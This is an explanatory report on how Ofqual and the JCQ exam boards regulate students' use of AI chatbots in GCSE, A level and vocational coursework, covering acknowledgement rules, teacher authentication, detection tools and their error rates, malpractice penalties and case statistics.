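# Ofqual and JCQ guidance on AI misuse in coursework and non-exam assessment

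## Who sets the rules on AI in coursework, and what do they allow?

Students in England take GCSEs at about 16, and many go on to A levels or vocational qualifications such as BTECs. Timed exams decide most GCSE and A level grades, but in many subjects part of the result depends on work that students produce over weeks or months, such as a history essay, a geography investigation or a portfolio of business assignments. Schools tend to call this coursework, though the official term in GCSEs and A levels is non-exam assessment (NEA).

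Teachers usually mark their own students' coursework and confirm that the students did it themselves. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, students have been able to get a chatbot to write some of it in seconds, and the bodies responsible for the qualifications have had to decide how much of this help to accept.

### From the regulator to the student

Ofqual, the independent regulator of qualifications and exams in England, regulates awarding organisations, the bodies that design and award qualifications. Those that offer GCSEs and A levels are usually called exam boards. Ofqual does not write the coursework rules that students follow, but a board must meet its Conditions of Recognition to stay regulated. Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026) is an advice note to the boards on how those Conditions apply when students use AI. The note covers only England.

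The boards make most of their common rules through the Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), their membership body. JCQ's reach is wider than Ofqual's because its members include WJEC in Wales and CCEA in Northern Ireland, as well as AQA, Pearson, Cambridge OCR and City & Guilds. A school that enters students with several boards therefore follows one set of instructions.

JCQ's *General regulations for approved centres* bind each centre, meaning a school, college or other place approved to run assessments, as the basis of its contract with the exam boards. The head of centre answers to the boards for compliance and must keep a written malpractice policy that explains when students may use AI and how they should acknowledge it. Teachers supervise and mark the work, and both teacher and student sign a declaration that it is the student's own. Ofqual relies on the same arrangement. In its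 *Senior leadership team briefing pack* (2026), it asked school leaders to brief their staff on JCQ's AI policy and did not issue its own.

Each exam board also publishes a specification for each subject, which overrides JCQ's common instructions where the two conflict. So a student who wants to know whether AI is allowed in a particular piece of work has to check the specification as well.

NEA covers more than the word "coursework" suggests. JCQ's *Instructions for conducting non-examination assessments (GCE & GCSE specifications)*, where GCE is the formal name for AS and A levels, use the regulators' narrow definition of an exam. The board must set it, and all candidates must sit it at the same time, under conditions the board lays down. Any assessment that doesn't meet all three requirements is NEA, including practical exams that schools hold on different dates. The regulators' principle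 is that NEA should be used only where it is the only valid way to assess essential knowledge and skills, meaning that the result measures what it is supposed to measure. A level geography, for example, requires each student to carry out an independent investigation, which seems hard to test in a two-hour paper. Students must define their own questions, and teachers may not offer a list of titles.

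In *Letter to Exam Board CEOs* (2026), Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, wrote that coursework is also intended to contribute to students' learning. JCQ has consistently taken a similar view, and gives the value of these assessments as its reason for adapting them to AI. That may no longer hold for every subject, as Bauckham announced forthcoming proposals to change the NEA in A level history and English in Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026).

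### The JCQ document since 2023

JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments: Protecting the Integrity of Qualifications* (2023) set out the boards' first common rules on chatbots. Later editions give its publication date as 26 April 2023, but it was already out four weeks earlier. AQA's *Artificial intelligence use in assessments* (2023), a notice telling schools that JCQ had published the guidance, is dated 29 March.

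The 2023 text gave examples of AI misuse but no real definition. JCQ instead warned that any use of AI was likely to be malpractice if it meant that students had not independently demonstrated their own attainment. It permitted AI use only if the assessment allowed internet access and the student could show that the final submission came from independent work and thinking.

JCQ revised *AI Use in Assessments* (2023) on 2 February 2024, after a survey that drew more than 1,500 responses. Its summary of the changes listed real malpractice cases, advice on private candidates (people who enter through a centre without being its regular students), a new section on marking, longer lists of AI tools and detection tools, and some simplified wording. The revision also removed the broad warning and the condition about internet access from the section on misuse, and added a two-part definition of misuse.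 This was arguably the most important change, but the summary did not list it.

JCQ published a second revision on 30 April 2025, with a new subtitle, *Your role in protecting the integrity of qualifications*. *AI Use in Assessments* (2025) addressed heads of centre as well as teachers and assessors, and changed the list of things centres "should" do to things they "must" do. JCQ added two more malpractice cases, a warning about laptops in exams, and an appendix of extracts from its other regulations. It also began calling the document "rules and guidance" instead of just "guidance".

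That revision still appears to be current. JCQ's new annual rulebooks, including *General Regulations for Approved Centres* (2026), took effect on 1 September 2026 but did not replace it. JCQ's *Instructions for conducting coursework* (2026), which covers project qualifications and some others outside the GCSE and A level rules, defines AI misuse by referring to the document under its 2025 title. The parallel NEA instructions still cite the old subtitle, which looks like an oversight. The authentication sheets that students and teachers sign did change in September 2026, when all the boards rewrote the AI wording, according to Pearson's *Updated non-examination assessment authentication sheets for all English qualifications* (2026).

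### When a student may use AI, and what must go with it

The default is more permissive than many students probably assume. JCQ expects candidates in many subjects to use AI tools when researching and planning their tasks, and normally gives them unrestricted access to resources. The limits are these:

- In formally supervised sessions students may not use the internet or their own devices, and can normally consult only their preparatory notes, unless the specification allows more.
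- Students may not use AI translation tools to generate work for assessment, although they may use an ordinary spelling and grammar check.
- A board's subject rules may be stricter than the common ones.
- Whatever tools a student has used, the submitted work must be in the student's own words and reflect independent work. Paraphrasing a chatbot is no more acceptable than copying it.

JCQ requires students who use AI to acknowledge it by naming the tool and giving the date it generated the content. If the tool provides its sources, the student must check them and reference them in the normal way. If it doesn't, the student must verify the content independently and reference the sources used to do so. The student must also keep a copy of the prompts and output in a form that cannot be edited, such as a screenshot, and submit it with the finished work and a brief explanation of how the material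 was used.

The purpose is to let the teacher compare the output with the essay and judge whether the use was appropriate. Citing just "ChatGPT" fails for the same reason as citing "Google" would, since neither tells the teacher what the student actually read. (JCQ's own specimen reference has a date in January 2027 but still names ChatGPT 3.5, a version from 2022.)

The duty also extends beyond copied text. Under the notice that students read before signing their declaration, they must reference any material they used to create ideas, even if they keep none of its wording. On that reading, a student who asks a chatbot to suggest angles on the causes of the First World War, and then writes every sentence alone, must still give the teacher a screenshot and an explanation. Students could easily miss this, especially when they use search engines, many of which now offer AI-written answers. Pearson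 recommends that schools advise students not to select "AI mode" at all.

### The definition of misuse and its loose end

Under the definition that JCQ introduced in 2024 and kept in 2025, AI misuse is where a student has used one or more AI tools, has not appropriately acknowledged this, *and* has submitted work that is not the student's own. JCQ then gives six examples, which it does not present as a complete list:

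1. copying or rewording parts of an AI tool's output, to the point where the work stops being the student's own;
2. copying or paraphrasing whole AI-generated responses;
3. having AI do parts of the task, so that the analysis, evaluation or calculations in them are not the student's;
4. failing to acknowledge AI tools used as a source of information;
5. incomplete or poor acknowledgement of AI tools;
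6. submitting work with intentionally incomplete or misleading references or bibliographies.

The examples do not fit the definition. Because of the word "and", a student commits misuse only if the acknowledgement is missing or inadequate and the work is not the student's own. Yet the list includes "incomplete or poor acknowledgement" by itself, so a student who reads a chatbot's summary of a topic, writes an entirely original essay and forgets to save the screenshot has committed misuse according to the list but not the definition. A student who copies a whole response and openly labels it as ChatGPT's also falls outside the definition, despite matching the example about whole responses.

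| | The work is the student's own | Part of the work is not the student's own |
|---|---|---|
| **AI use properly acknowledged** | Allowed, with full marks available | Outside the definition, but matches some of the examples; no marks for the part that AI supplied |
| **AI use not properly acknowledged** | Outside the definition, but matches some of the examples | Misuse on either reading |

The ambiguity in the definition matters less in practice than it might, because other rules also apply. The coursework instructions forbid using AI tools without acknowledgement, separately from their bans on "misuse" of AI and on submitting work that is not one's own. The NEA instructions for GCSEs and A levels similarly ban using "books, the internet or other sources" without attribution, which presumably includes AI, although the sentence does not name it. A student who does not acknowledge using AI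 has therefore broken a rule under any reading of the definition. It remains unclear how seriously a board should treat the omission when nobody doubts that the student wrote the work.

In none of the six cases that JCQ has published did a board act on poor acknowledgement alone, so they do not settle whether that counts as misuse. In the closest case, an A level art student researched in another language and put the material into English with DeepL, an AI translation tool. OCR found a breach because the student had not acknowledged the tool, but it also considered that the translation had made it unclear which ideas and understanding were the student's own. Both parts of the definition therefore applied, as they did in the more ordinary cases of pasted ChatGPT text. A teacher with a careless but honest student has little guidance, except that JCQ's instructions let schools deal with most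 such problems internally if they are found before the student signs the declaration.

### Why honest use can still cost marks

Acknowledging AI use protects a student from an accusation of concealment but earns no credit for what the AI produced. Marks are for the knowledge, understanding and skill the student has shown, and a passage from a chatbot shows none of these.

In 2023 and 2024, JCQ reminded students that they would not be rewarded if they used AI *so that* they had not independently met the marking criteria. The 2025 text drops the words "so that", and the sentence now reads as if any use of AI means a student has failed to meet the criteria. Read literally, it would make the system for acknowledging AI use pointless. The change is probably a drafting slip, because the section on marking keeps the narrower wording, and in both of JCQ's worked examples the assessor withholds credit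 only for the part where the student relied on AI.

One of these is a piece of A level history coursework for Pearson. The student has cited both sources and AI tools properly, and the essay is clear and coherent but lacks depth. The assessor at first places it high in Level 3 of the mark scheme, at 22 to 24 marks in a range of 17 to 24. One strand of the Level 3 description covers the student's analysis of three historical works, which involves picking out their key points and explaining how and why they differ. The student relied solely on an AI tool for that section, and submitted the prompts and output as the rules require. The assessor cannot give credit for that strand, so moves the essay down to the middle of Level 3 (19 to 21 marks) and awards 20, two to four marks below the first estimate. JCQ offers no formula for the deduction, and another assessor might reasonably have awarded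 19 or 21.

The other example is from a BTEC Level 3 business unit in which students compare two businesses. The assessor doesn't add up marks but checks the work against separate criteria for Pass, Merit and Distinction, and a student must meet every Distinction criterion to get a Distinction. This student's work appears to meet them all. But the student relied on AI to discuss how one of the businesses might react to future changes, and although they fully acknowledged this, they showed no understanding beyond what the tool had supplied. The assessor therefore doesn't award the one criterion that covers this discussion, and the unit grade falls from Distinction to Merit.

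The same kind of lapse therefore has different consequences in the two qualifications. The history assessor judges the essay as a whole, so a strong section can make up for a weak one. Nothing can make up for a missed criterion in the BTEC unit, so the student loses a grade over a few paragraphs. JCQ tells assessors to keep a clear record of such decisions, as feedback for the student and in case of an internal appeal or a check by the board.

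Students have an awkward incentive to hide AI use. The history student who attached the screenshots got 20, but would have got 22 or more by deleting the references and escaping notice. Nothing in the marking rules offsets this, so apart from conscience, the case for honesty depends on the chance that a teacher or moderator will spot the hidden use and on penalties that go as far as disqualification.

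### AI as a marker

Since February 2024, JCQ has let each centre decide, after considering data privacy, whether its teachers may use AI tools to help mark coursework. The tool may not be the only marker. A teacher or other assessor must read the whole piece, decide its mark regardless of what the tool suggested, and take responsibility for the result.

The instructions in force since September 2026 bar AI as the "sole or primary means" of marking, subject to any further guidance from the regulators. The 2024/25 coursework instructions, extracts of which JCQ reprinted in its 2025 document, barred it only as the "sole means". In the declaration they sign, teachers still confirm only that AI was not the "sole form of marking", that they reviewed the work in its entirety, and that they determined the final mark. A teacher who let a tool propose every mark, but read each essay through and agreed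 with each mark, could probably sign the declaration honestly and might still have broken the rule.

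## How do teachers establish that work is the student's own?

Teachers authenticate a piece of work by satisfying themselves that it is the student's own and then confirming this in writing. A finished essay does not prove who wrote it, so teachers have to rely mostly on what they know of the student and what they have seen of the work in progress.

Long essays are probably the hardest work for teachers to authenticate. Booth (2026) reported in *Ofqual boss hears pupils’ confessions on AI* that extended writing accounts for 20% of the marks in A level history and English, and that essays can run to 4,000 words.

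### From the first lesson to the last draft

Under JCQ's *Instructions for conducting non-examination assessments (GCE & GCSE specifications)* (2026), schools must ensure that every student reads the declaration of authentication before starting, but students may not sign it until they have finished the work and handed it in. The section on setting tasks in the 2025 edition had no such rule. In April 2026, Ofqual had suggested that students might complete a declaration before an assessment to confirm that they understood what was expected. JCQ's new rule goes about halfway towards that. JCQ also now requires each school's coursework policy to explain how teachers will authenticate work.

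JCQ requires teachers to supervise every student enough to authenticate the work, but does not say how much supervision that takes. Students may write elsewhere, without a teacher watching, if the school is confident that the work is their own. The 2024/25 coursework instructions, which JCQ reprinted in its AI guidance, did require some direct supervision in all cases. Individual subjects can have stricter rules. Schools Week's *AI should be the making of coursework not its breaking*, an opinion article about film studies, quotes OCR's specification as requiring direct teacher supervision.

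JCQ suggests setting aside class time, where appropriate, for students to complete part of an essay under supervision. It also advises teachers to look at the work at intermediate stages to check that it is on schedule and that each version follows naturally from the one before.

JCQ allows teachers to give general advice on a draft, after which the student may redraft. A teacher who gives detailed advice on how to meet the marking criteria must record it and take it into account when marking. Teachers may not give a provisional mark and then let the student revise.

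### Comparison and conversation

Teachers can compare the final essay with the student's other work. JCQ recommends using work done in class or under supervision, and comparing spelling, grammar, tone, vocabulary, complexity and general understanding. Homework is a poorer guide, since the student may have used AI for that too. Even a clear difference can have an innocent explanation. For example, a student who has spent months on one question should write better about it than in a timed essay on a topic they revised the night before.

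If a teacher has doubts, the *Senior leadership team briefing pack* recommends a conversation in which the student explains their thinking and how they produced the work. According to Ofqual's *Talking to students about AI in coursework* (2026), 55% of teachers plan to ask students to explain work that raises concerns, and 40% plan to discuss the AI rules before submission. Ofqual does not say which teachers it asked, or how many. CBAC's *Preventing AI Misuse in Assessments*, a summary for teachers, recommends talking to students about their work throughout, before marking starts. That seems wiser, because a teacher who talks to every student isn't accusing any of them.

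Talking to a student about their essay is a better test of whether they understand it than of whether they wrote it. If they can't explain a central argument, the teacher has good reason to look further. But an honest student may explain their work badly because they are nervous, and a student can learn to explain an essay they didn't write.

### What the signatures confirm

The student signs first and the teacher afterwards. JCQ includes both declarations in its 2026/27 instructions:

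| Who signs | What they confirm |
|---|---|
| Student | The work is their own; they have clearly referenced all sources and acknowledged any AI use; they have kept the work confidential; they produced it under the conditions set for the assessment |
| Teacher | The school took all reasonable steps, including steps against AI misuse, to make sure the work is solely the student's; to the best of the teacher's knowledge, the student referenced any sources and used and acknowledged AI appropriately; the teacher recorded any help given; the student worked under the required conditions; the teacher reviewed all the work, decided the mark and did not leave the marking to AI; the school checked that its teachers marked to the same standard |

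A false declaration by either the student or the teacher is malpractice. In the body of the instructions, JCQ describes the teacher as confirming that the work "is solely that of the candidate concerned", but on the form the teacher confirms only that the school took reasonable steps to make sure of this. A teacher could therefore sign truthfully even if the work turns out not to be solely the student's. The same text describes the student's work as "unaided", which is odd when students may use AI tools and receive general advice, and the student's own declaration leaves that word out.

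The changes for 2026/27 affect paperwork as well as wording. For English qualifications, Pearson will still accept old sheets that schools had already completed for the November 2026 exam series. For June 2027, it will treat failure to use the new sheets as malpractice, but its moderators will first ask the school for them. The old sheet for the GCSE English spoken language assessment already contained an AI declaration.

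Vocational students sign a very similar form. City & Guilds warns on its *NEA Candidate and Assessor Declaration of Authenticity* (2026) that it will return the work, delaying marking, if either signature is missing. Some boards also ask the school for an assurance. AQA's *Exams Administration* page, for instance, includes a centre declaration sheet on which the school confirms that students' work is authentic and that it has standardised its marking.

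### Refusing work, before and after the student signs

JCQ tells teachers not to accept work, and to record a mark of zero, if they cannot confirm that it is the student's own and that the student completed it under the required conditions. A student who hands in nothing is marked absent instead. The teacher doesn't have to prove that the student used AI. The rule protects the qualification, but it is hard on an honest student whose teacher barely knows them. Schools must have an internal appeals procedure for their assessment decisions, which presumably covers a decision to reject work.

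What happens next depends on whether the student has signed:

- Before the student signs, the school deals with the problem under its own procedures and does not have to report it to the board. It must record any work that is not the student's own. There are exceptions for breaches of the assessment conditions, such as having forbidden notes or communicating with other students, and for leaks of the board's confidential material. The school must report those at any stage.
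- After the student signs, the head of centre must notify the board, on a form called JCQ/M1. If the board finds malpractice, it applies a penalty.

JCQ's text is not entirely consistent on this. JCQ begins its malpractice section by telling schools to inform the board immediately of any suspected malpractice, and elsewhere tells them to contact the board's malpractice team whenever suspected malpractice is the reason they can't authenticate work. But I expect schools to follow the before-and-after rule, because it is more specific and JCQ repeats it in its AI guidance. There, JCQ says teachers should not refer work to the board for a decision before authenticating it.

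A school can handle a problem internally only before the student signs the declaration of authentication. JCQ wants the student to sign as soon as the work is complete, so a teacher who first becomes suspicious while marking will usually be too late. If two students copy the same paragraph from a chatbot, one can end up correcting a draft and the other under investigation by an exam board, because only the first student's teacher read the drafts. JCQ warns that accepting suspect work without investigating it is likely to be staff malpractice, and under the JCQ instructions so is failing to report a suspicion.

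### What moderation adds

After the school submits its marks, the exam board's moderator checks a sample of work from across the range of attainment to keep marking consistent between schools. The moderator compares the teacher's marks with the published criteria, so a mark of 34 out of 40 will look right if the essay meets the criteria for that mark, even if the student didn't write it.

Moderators sometimes notice AI text, and have started some of the malpractice cases JCQ has published. But they see only some of the students' work and have never met the students. Ofqual has also warned that moderators who concentrate too much on AI could have less time and attention for the rest of their job. If moderation reveals that a school did not authenticate work properly, the board can set the mark to zero. In 2024/25 JCQ said the board *would* do so, but since 2025/26 it has listed zero as one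 possible outcome.

### Private candidates

Most of these checks assume that a teacher has taught the student for a year or more, but private candidates may study alone or with a distance-learning provider.

JCQ requires private candidates to enrol with an approved centre before they begin any coursework, and that centre must authenticate and mark it. A centre that does not teach face to face must arrange regular contact between the student and a tutor, from before the work starts until submission. The tutor must know the student's general standard well enough to judge whether the work is within the student's abilities, as a classroom teacher must.

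Authenticating work is much harder in distance learning, where the tutor may never have seen the student write. JCQ acknowledges this and tells centres to plan for it before they accept an entry. It suggests having the student do some of the work under supervision, reviewing their work in other qualifications, and holding a short discussion with them. Supervised writing looks the most useful of these because it gives the tutor at least one sample they know the student wrote.

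### The 16 warning signs

JCQ lists 16 features that may indicate AI misuse. They fall into five rough types, and advances in AI have affected some more than others:

| Type | JCQ's signs | How well they hold up with newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch with the student | Style unlike their other work; typed work from a student who normally writes by hand; unusually wordy or exaggerated language | Fairly well, since they depend on knowing the student |
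| Language | American spelling or currency; vocabulary wrong for the level; muddled first and third person; shifts of style within the work | Weaker, as current models write consistently and in a range of registers |
| Sources and facts | No quotations or references; references nobody can trace; nothing after a certain date; confident errors | Much weaker, as many chatbots now search the web and cite real pages |
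| Fit with the task | Missing graphs or tables; no local or topical knowledge; generic content | Partly weakened, although a model has not attended the lessons or the field trip |
| Leftovers | A chatbot's warnings about its own limits; repeated conclusions or essay structures | Largely outdated, as models can write a long essay in one attempt |

JCQ concedes some of this in its list, noting that AI tools can adapt their vocabulary and that some produce quotations and references. Its summary of the April 2025 revision lists no change to the signs, so they describe chatbots at least 18 months old.

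Signs of AI use that have become less reliable can still be strong evidence when they appear. A reference to a book that does not exist, for example, needs explaining. But teachers can now conclude very little from the absence of these signs, which is the bigger problem. Several signs also have ordinary causes, such as a spellchecker set to American English. Typing is a particularly poor clue because JCQ tells schools to let students word-process their coursework.

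Bauckham adds a sign that is not on JCQ's list. In a Schools Week article, *Pupils using AI to do coursework are cheating themselves* (2026), he wrote that teachers increasingly receive submissions much longer than they expected.

### What a detection tool can add

AI detection tools estimate how likely it is that AI produced a text. JCQ names four (Copyleaks, GPTZero, Sapling and Turnitin) without endorsing them. According to JCQ, the tools measure a difference in word choice: language models tend to choose common combinations of words, while people vary theirs more. Teachers may use the tools to check work or to follow up an existing concern, as one part of an overall judgement. JCQ says using more than one may be helpful. Eduqas' *Preventing AI Misuse in Assessments* tells teachers not to rely entirely on the tools.

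Ofqual similarly advises exam boards to treat the output of AI detection tools as evidence but never as the sole determinant, and to consider the risk of false positives (human work flagged as AI) and false negatives (AI work that the tool misses).

Neither Ofqual nor JCQ gives an error rate for any AI detection tool, but JCQ says accuracy varies with the tool, the AI model, the mix of human and AI text, and the writer's competence in English. If a tool looks for predictable wording, it could unfairly flag a student who writes in a second language and keeps to common phrases. Tes, a magazine for teachers, reported that Manjinder Kainth, chief executive of the AI marking company Graide, claimed traditional detection algorithms were often biased against English language learners. He was arguing for a different technology, and Tes gave no figures, but his claim fits JCQ's account of how the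 tools work.

Even a fairly accurate tool can produce many false accusations. Suppose, purely hypothetically, that a detector catches 80% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 2% of human ones, and that schools run 1,000 essays through it:

| | If AI wrote 10% of the essays | If AI wrote 2% of the essays |
|---|---|---|
| AI essays flagged | 80 of 100 | 16 of 20 |
| Human essays flagged | 18 of 900 | about 20 of 980 |
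| Total flags | 98 | about 36 |
| Share of flags that are false | 18% | about 55% |

The tool is equally accurate in both columns. But when few students cheat, the 2% of honest essays it wrongly flags can outnumber the AI essays it catches. A teacher who reads a flag as "98% certain" has confused how rarely the tool flags honest work with how often its flags are right.

Bias would make this worse for some students. If the same hypothetical tool wrongly flagged 10% of the essays that second-language writers wrote themselves, and 10 of 100 such writers had used AI, it would flag eight AI essays and nine written without AI.

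The figures look much better if the teacher tests only essays that already seem suspicious. If AI wrote 50 of 100 such essays, the detector would correctly flag 40 and wrongly flag one. So a detector is probably more useful for following up a concern than for screening a whole year group, although JCQ permits both.

A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes. In the 10% example, if the two tools' errors were unrelated, the second would be expected to flag less than one of the 18 honest essays that the first wrongly flagged. But if both tools flag predictable wording, both may flag an honest student who writes plainly, and in the worst case the second would flag all 18 again. The teacher would then have two matching reports but hardly more evidence than before. JCQ does not mention this, or say what to do when the tools disagree.

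### How far to trust the teacher

Since no tool can settle whether work is the student's own, JCQ relies on the teacher, who it says knows the student best and is best placed to judge. It is reasonable to think that teachers judge better than moderators or software, but that does not show how often they are right, and JCQ gives no figures. Experience may not improve their judgement much, because they seldom learn the truth unless the student confesses.

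Ofqual's statements are in tension. In March 2026 its *Senior leadership team briefing pack* gave leaders this message for their teachers: "If something doesn't sound like them, question it." According to Booth, Bauckham told a conference that same month that AI use was getting harder to detect and that students had privately admitted to him that they used it. By November Ofqual was telling the boards that it was increasingly difficult to establish reliably whether unsupervised work, especially extended writing, was entirely the student's own. One contributor to Tes went further, arguing that language models had "effectively killed off independent written coursework".

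### The burden of vouching for one's own students

These checks take time. A teacher who spends 15 minutes discussing an essay with each of 25 history students needs more than six hours, before any marking. Steve Evans, deputy director of product at OCR, acknowledged at an education conference that AI places a "significant burden" on teachers, who need a close relationship with every student to spot undeclared use. Tes reported that Christina Jones, who runs a trust of schools in the Tees area, told the same event that making teachers responsible for identifying AI puts huge pressure on them, and called for a wider debate about how to give them the time and skills they need.

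Bauckham also describes an "ethical" burden in deciding when to refer a student to the exam board. The teacher has usually taught the student, advised on the drafts and marked the essay, and must then decide whether to confirm that it is the student's own work. Refusing means a zero for someone they know, possibly based only on a hunch, while signing despite real doubts means making a false declaration. Schools also have an interest in good results. JCQ's conflict-of-interest rules cover teachers who assess relatives or close friends, but not this more ordinary conflict.

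The boards' public replies have been mild. Evans wanted a debate about redesigning coursework to make good use of AI while guarding against undeclared use. When Bauckham asked the boards in March for stricter authentication, a JCQ spokesperson told Booth that malpractice "is not widespread", but agreed that the boards must keep adapting how they prevent and detect it. JCQ has also produced a poster, an information sheet and presentations for schools. These may save teachers some time explaining the rules, but teachers still have to read drafts and talk to students about them.

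## What penalties follow, and how many AI cases are proven?

Once a student has signed the declaration of authentication, the exam board decides whether they committed malpractice and what penalty they should get. JCQ's member boards share one procedure and one scale of penalties, which they publish in JCQ's *Suspected Malpractice Policies and Procedures* (2025). That edition covered 2025/26, including the summer 2026 exams.

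### How a board investigates

Most AI cases probably start with a report from the school, but moderators, examiners, other students and anonymous sources can also raise a suspicion. The board runs the investigation and usually asks the head of centre, or a senior colleague the head nominates, to gather the evidence. This person must not be in charge of the department concerned or have a personal interest in the outcome.

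The school must tell the student what the allegation is, show them the evidence, explain the possible penalties and give them time to respond in writing. If the student is a child, the school must also keep their parents or carers informed. In May 2026 JCQ added checks to the reporting form so schools have to confirm they have respected the student's rights.

If nobody disputes the evidence, a member of the board's staff can decide the case alone. The school then has 14 days to ask for a Malpractice Committee, which considers the case afresh and may impose a heavier penalty. Other cases go straight to the committee, which can also be one person, as long as that person did not gather the evidence. The student can't attend, but can read the case papers and send a final statement.

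The committee decides on the balance of probabilities, meaning whether malpractice is more likely than not. This is a fairly low standard of proof for a penalty that could deprive someone of an A level. A committee could also find malpractice too readily if it accepts a detection tool's score without question, since such tools may flag many honest essays. Even if the evidence is inconclusive, the board may refuse to accept the work or issue a result. JCQ says the board may then award an estimated grade for the affected part "where appropriate".

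### The scale of penalties

JCQ lists nine penalties, which fall into three groups. It also suggests when each group suits a case of plagiarism, which in JCQ's rules includes AI misuse:

| Group | What the board can do | When JCQ suggests it for plagiarism |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Warn the student that further malpractice within a set period may bring a specified penalty | A minor amount of plagiarism, or poor referencing in places |
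| Loss of marks | Give zero for a section, a component (such as the coursework in an A level) or a unit | Copying from a source the student listed or acknowledged, or minor copying from one they did not |
| Loss of aggregation or certification | Disqualify the student from units, a qualification or all that board's qualifications in the series or year; bar them from entering exams for a set period | Copying from a source the student did not list, or copying that makes up the substance of the work even though they listed the source |

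"Aggregation" means combining the results of separate units into a grade. JCQ lists false declarations of authenticity separately. The penalty is heavier if most or all of the work is not the student's than if only some sections are not.

JCQ's definition of misuse doesn't make clear how to treat a student who is careless but honest, but its penalty table suggests a warning for "poor referencing in places". Read literally, the table also suggests disqualification for copying more than a minor amount from an unacknowledged chatbot. Boards can be more lenient, because JCQ treats the table as guidance and tells committees to consider the least severe penalty first.

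The penalties also have to outweigh the marks students can lose by admitting AI use, which were two to four out of an estimated 22 to 24 in JCQ's history example. If students caught hiding AI use lost all their coursework marks, hiding it would still gain them marks on average unless the chance of being caught was above roughly 9% to 17%. The risk of losing the whole A level lowers that threshold considerably.

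Exam boards do not usually give much weight to a penalty's knock-on effects, such as a lost university place. Students can normally retake the assessment at the next opportunity unless the board has barred them. Schools are not allowed to withdraw a student from the qualification to avoid a penalty, and doing so is itself treated as suspected malpractice.

### Who can appeal

Students have a right to appeal against any penalty, but only private candidates can appeal directly. For other students, the appeal has to come from the head of centre, normally within 14 days of receiving the decision. JCQ also gives the school, rather than the student, the right to contest a decision made by a single member of staff.

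This seems to be a weakness in AI cases, because the school that must decide whether to appeal is often the one that reported the student. A head who shares the teacher's suspicion has little reason to appeal when the exam board agrees.

### Penalties for staff

JCQ says boards will also act against staff who knowingly accept work that is not the student's own, or who fail to check it. A board can give a teacher a written warning, require training, or put conditions on or suspend their involvement in its assessments. It cannot discipline or dismiss them as an employee, because that decision is up to the school.

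The staff penalty table has no entry for signing off inauthentic work. A teacher who knowingly did so would presumably have committed deception, since JCQ's examples of deception include fabricating authentication statements. The only penalty JCQ suggests for deception is suspension. A teacher who failed to check would more likely have committed maladministration, for which JCQ suggests penalties ranging from a warning to suspension. Failing to report a significant case can also lead to suspension. JCQ does not accept ignorance of the rules as a mitigating factor by itself.

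None of JCQ's published AI cases mentions a penalty for a teacher. In the nearest example outside those cases, OCR suspended a staff member for four years for secretly improving students' health and social care coursework before a moderator's visit.

### Are like cases treated alike?

JCQ has published six anonymised AI cases, involving eight students, in an appendix to its AI guidance. The qualifications involved include Cambridge Nationals, which are vocational, and the Extended Project, an independent piece of research that many students do alongside A levels.

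| Case and board | Evidence | What the student said | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A level history, student A (AQA) | Teacher noticed an unfamiliar style; detection tool rated AI highly likely | Admitted using ChatGPT to produce a "guideline", but claimed to have submitted it by accident | Disqualification from the A level |
| A level history, student B (AQA) | Teacher noticed an unfamiliar style; detection tool suggested a mix of AI and human writing | Admitted using ChatGPT to improve the work and add new content | Zero for the coursework |
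| Cambridge Nationals, two students (OCR) | Moderator noticed missing references; Turnitin suggested AI | Both admitted it | Zero for the affected learning objectives |
| Extended Project (Pearson) | Detection tool flagged several sections in a regular check; manual review agreed | Declined to comment | Disqualification from the qualification |
| GCSE religious studies exam (AQA) | Examiner noticed American spellings and advanced language; detection tool gave a high probability | Denied it | Zero for one component, and later for others |
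| A level art (OCR) | Teacher noticed inconsistent writing; school estimated that AI had influenced 98% of the content | Admitted translating sources with DeepL | Zero for the component |
| Criminology diploma (WJEC) | Text matched AI-generated notes the student had brought in; detection tool agreed | Admitted using AI for one section of the notes | Zero for that section, which cost them the qualification |

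Penalties generally rise with the share of the work that came from AI. The two history students are the easiest to compare because they had the same board and school. Student A submitted a ChatGPT text as their essay and was disqualified from the A level. Student B used ChatGPT for part of theirs and lost only the coursework marks, which make up 20% of the total. That penalty would still lower a student who otherwise scored 75% on every part to 60% overall.

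The other comparisons are less reassuring. The Extended Project student and the two Cambridge Nationals students had all used AI for several parts of their work without saying so, but only the Extended Project student was disqualified from the qualification. The Cambridge Nationals students may have been treated more leniently because they had learned about plagiarism but nobody had specifically mentioned AI to them, or because one had asked ChatGPT for help after finding their teacher's support "too infrequent". The Extended Project is also essentially one piece of work, so removing the marks for it would leave very little. But JCQ doesn't say whether any of this affected the decisions, or whether the Extended Project student's silence counted against them.

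The penalty in the religious studies case looks lenient. The school had failed to disable internet access on the student's word processor, and AQA found that the student had used AI to write exam answers. JCQ's table suggests disqualification for a student who uses a phone in an exam, but this student lost marks instead, perhaps because the school was partly at fault. This is also the only case in which a student denied using AI, and the evidence was weaker than in most of the others. It consisted of the examiner's impression, the detection tool's score and, after results, the school's view that the grades were out of character. AQA then relied on the same kind of detection software to identify the other affected papers.

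By contrast, OCR's decision on the art student seems harsh. The student had only translated research material but got the same penalty as the history student who had ChatGPT write new content. A translation can be machine-written throughout and still express a student's own thoughts, so the school's estimate of 98% doesn't show that 98% of the ideas came from software. JCQ's account is also confusing about intent. It says the student knew this use of DeepL was not allowed but didn't know that DeepL used AI.

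The criminology student received one of the mildest penalties but had one of the worst outcomes. WJEC removed the marks for one section, and the student failed to get the qualification because it requires a minimum mark on every criterion. The history student, who lost the marks for an entire component, could still get an A level.

Six of the eight students admitted using AI, which made most of these cases much easier to decide. JCQ chose the cases to illustrate different contexts, so they are not a representative sample. No student in the six cases received only a warning, the mildest outcome, although warnings are common in Ofqual's figures for plagiarism as a whole.

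### How many cases the boards have proven

Ofqual's *Malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) reports 100 proven cases of AI plagiarism in England in summer 2025, up from 85 the year before. Ofqual released those figures on 11 December 2025 and had not published figures for summer 2026 by early December 2026.

Vocational qualifications produced many more cases. In May 2026 Ofqual published malpractice figures for them for the first time since 2021 (Camden, 2026, *Cheating now worst in functional skills exams*). The figures cover Functional Skills, which are alternatives to GCSE English and maths, and qualifications that count in school and college performance tables.

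| Qualifications | Proven AI plagiarism cases | Share of student plagiarism cases | Share of all student malpractice cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCSE, AS and A level, summer 2024 | 85 | 55.4% | 1.7% |
| GCSE, AS and A level, summer 2025 | 100 | 75.0% | 2.0% |
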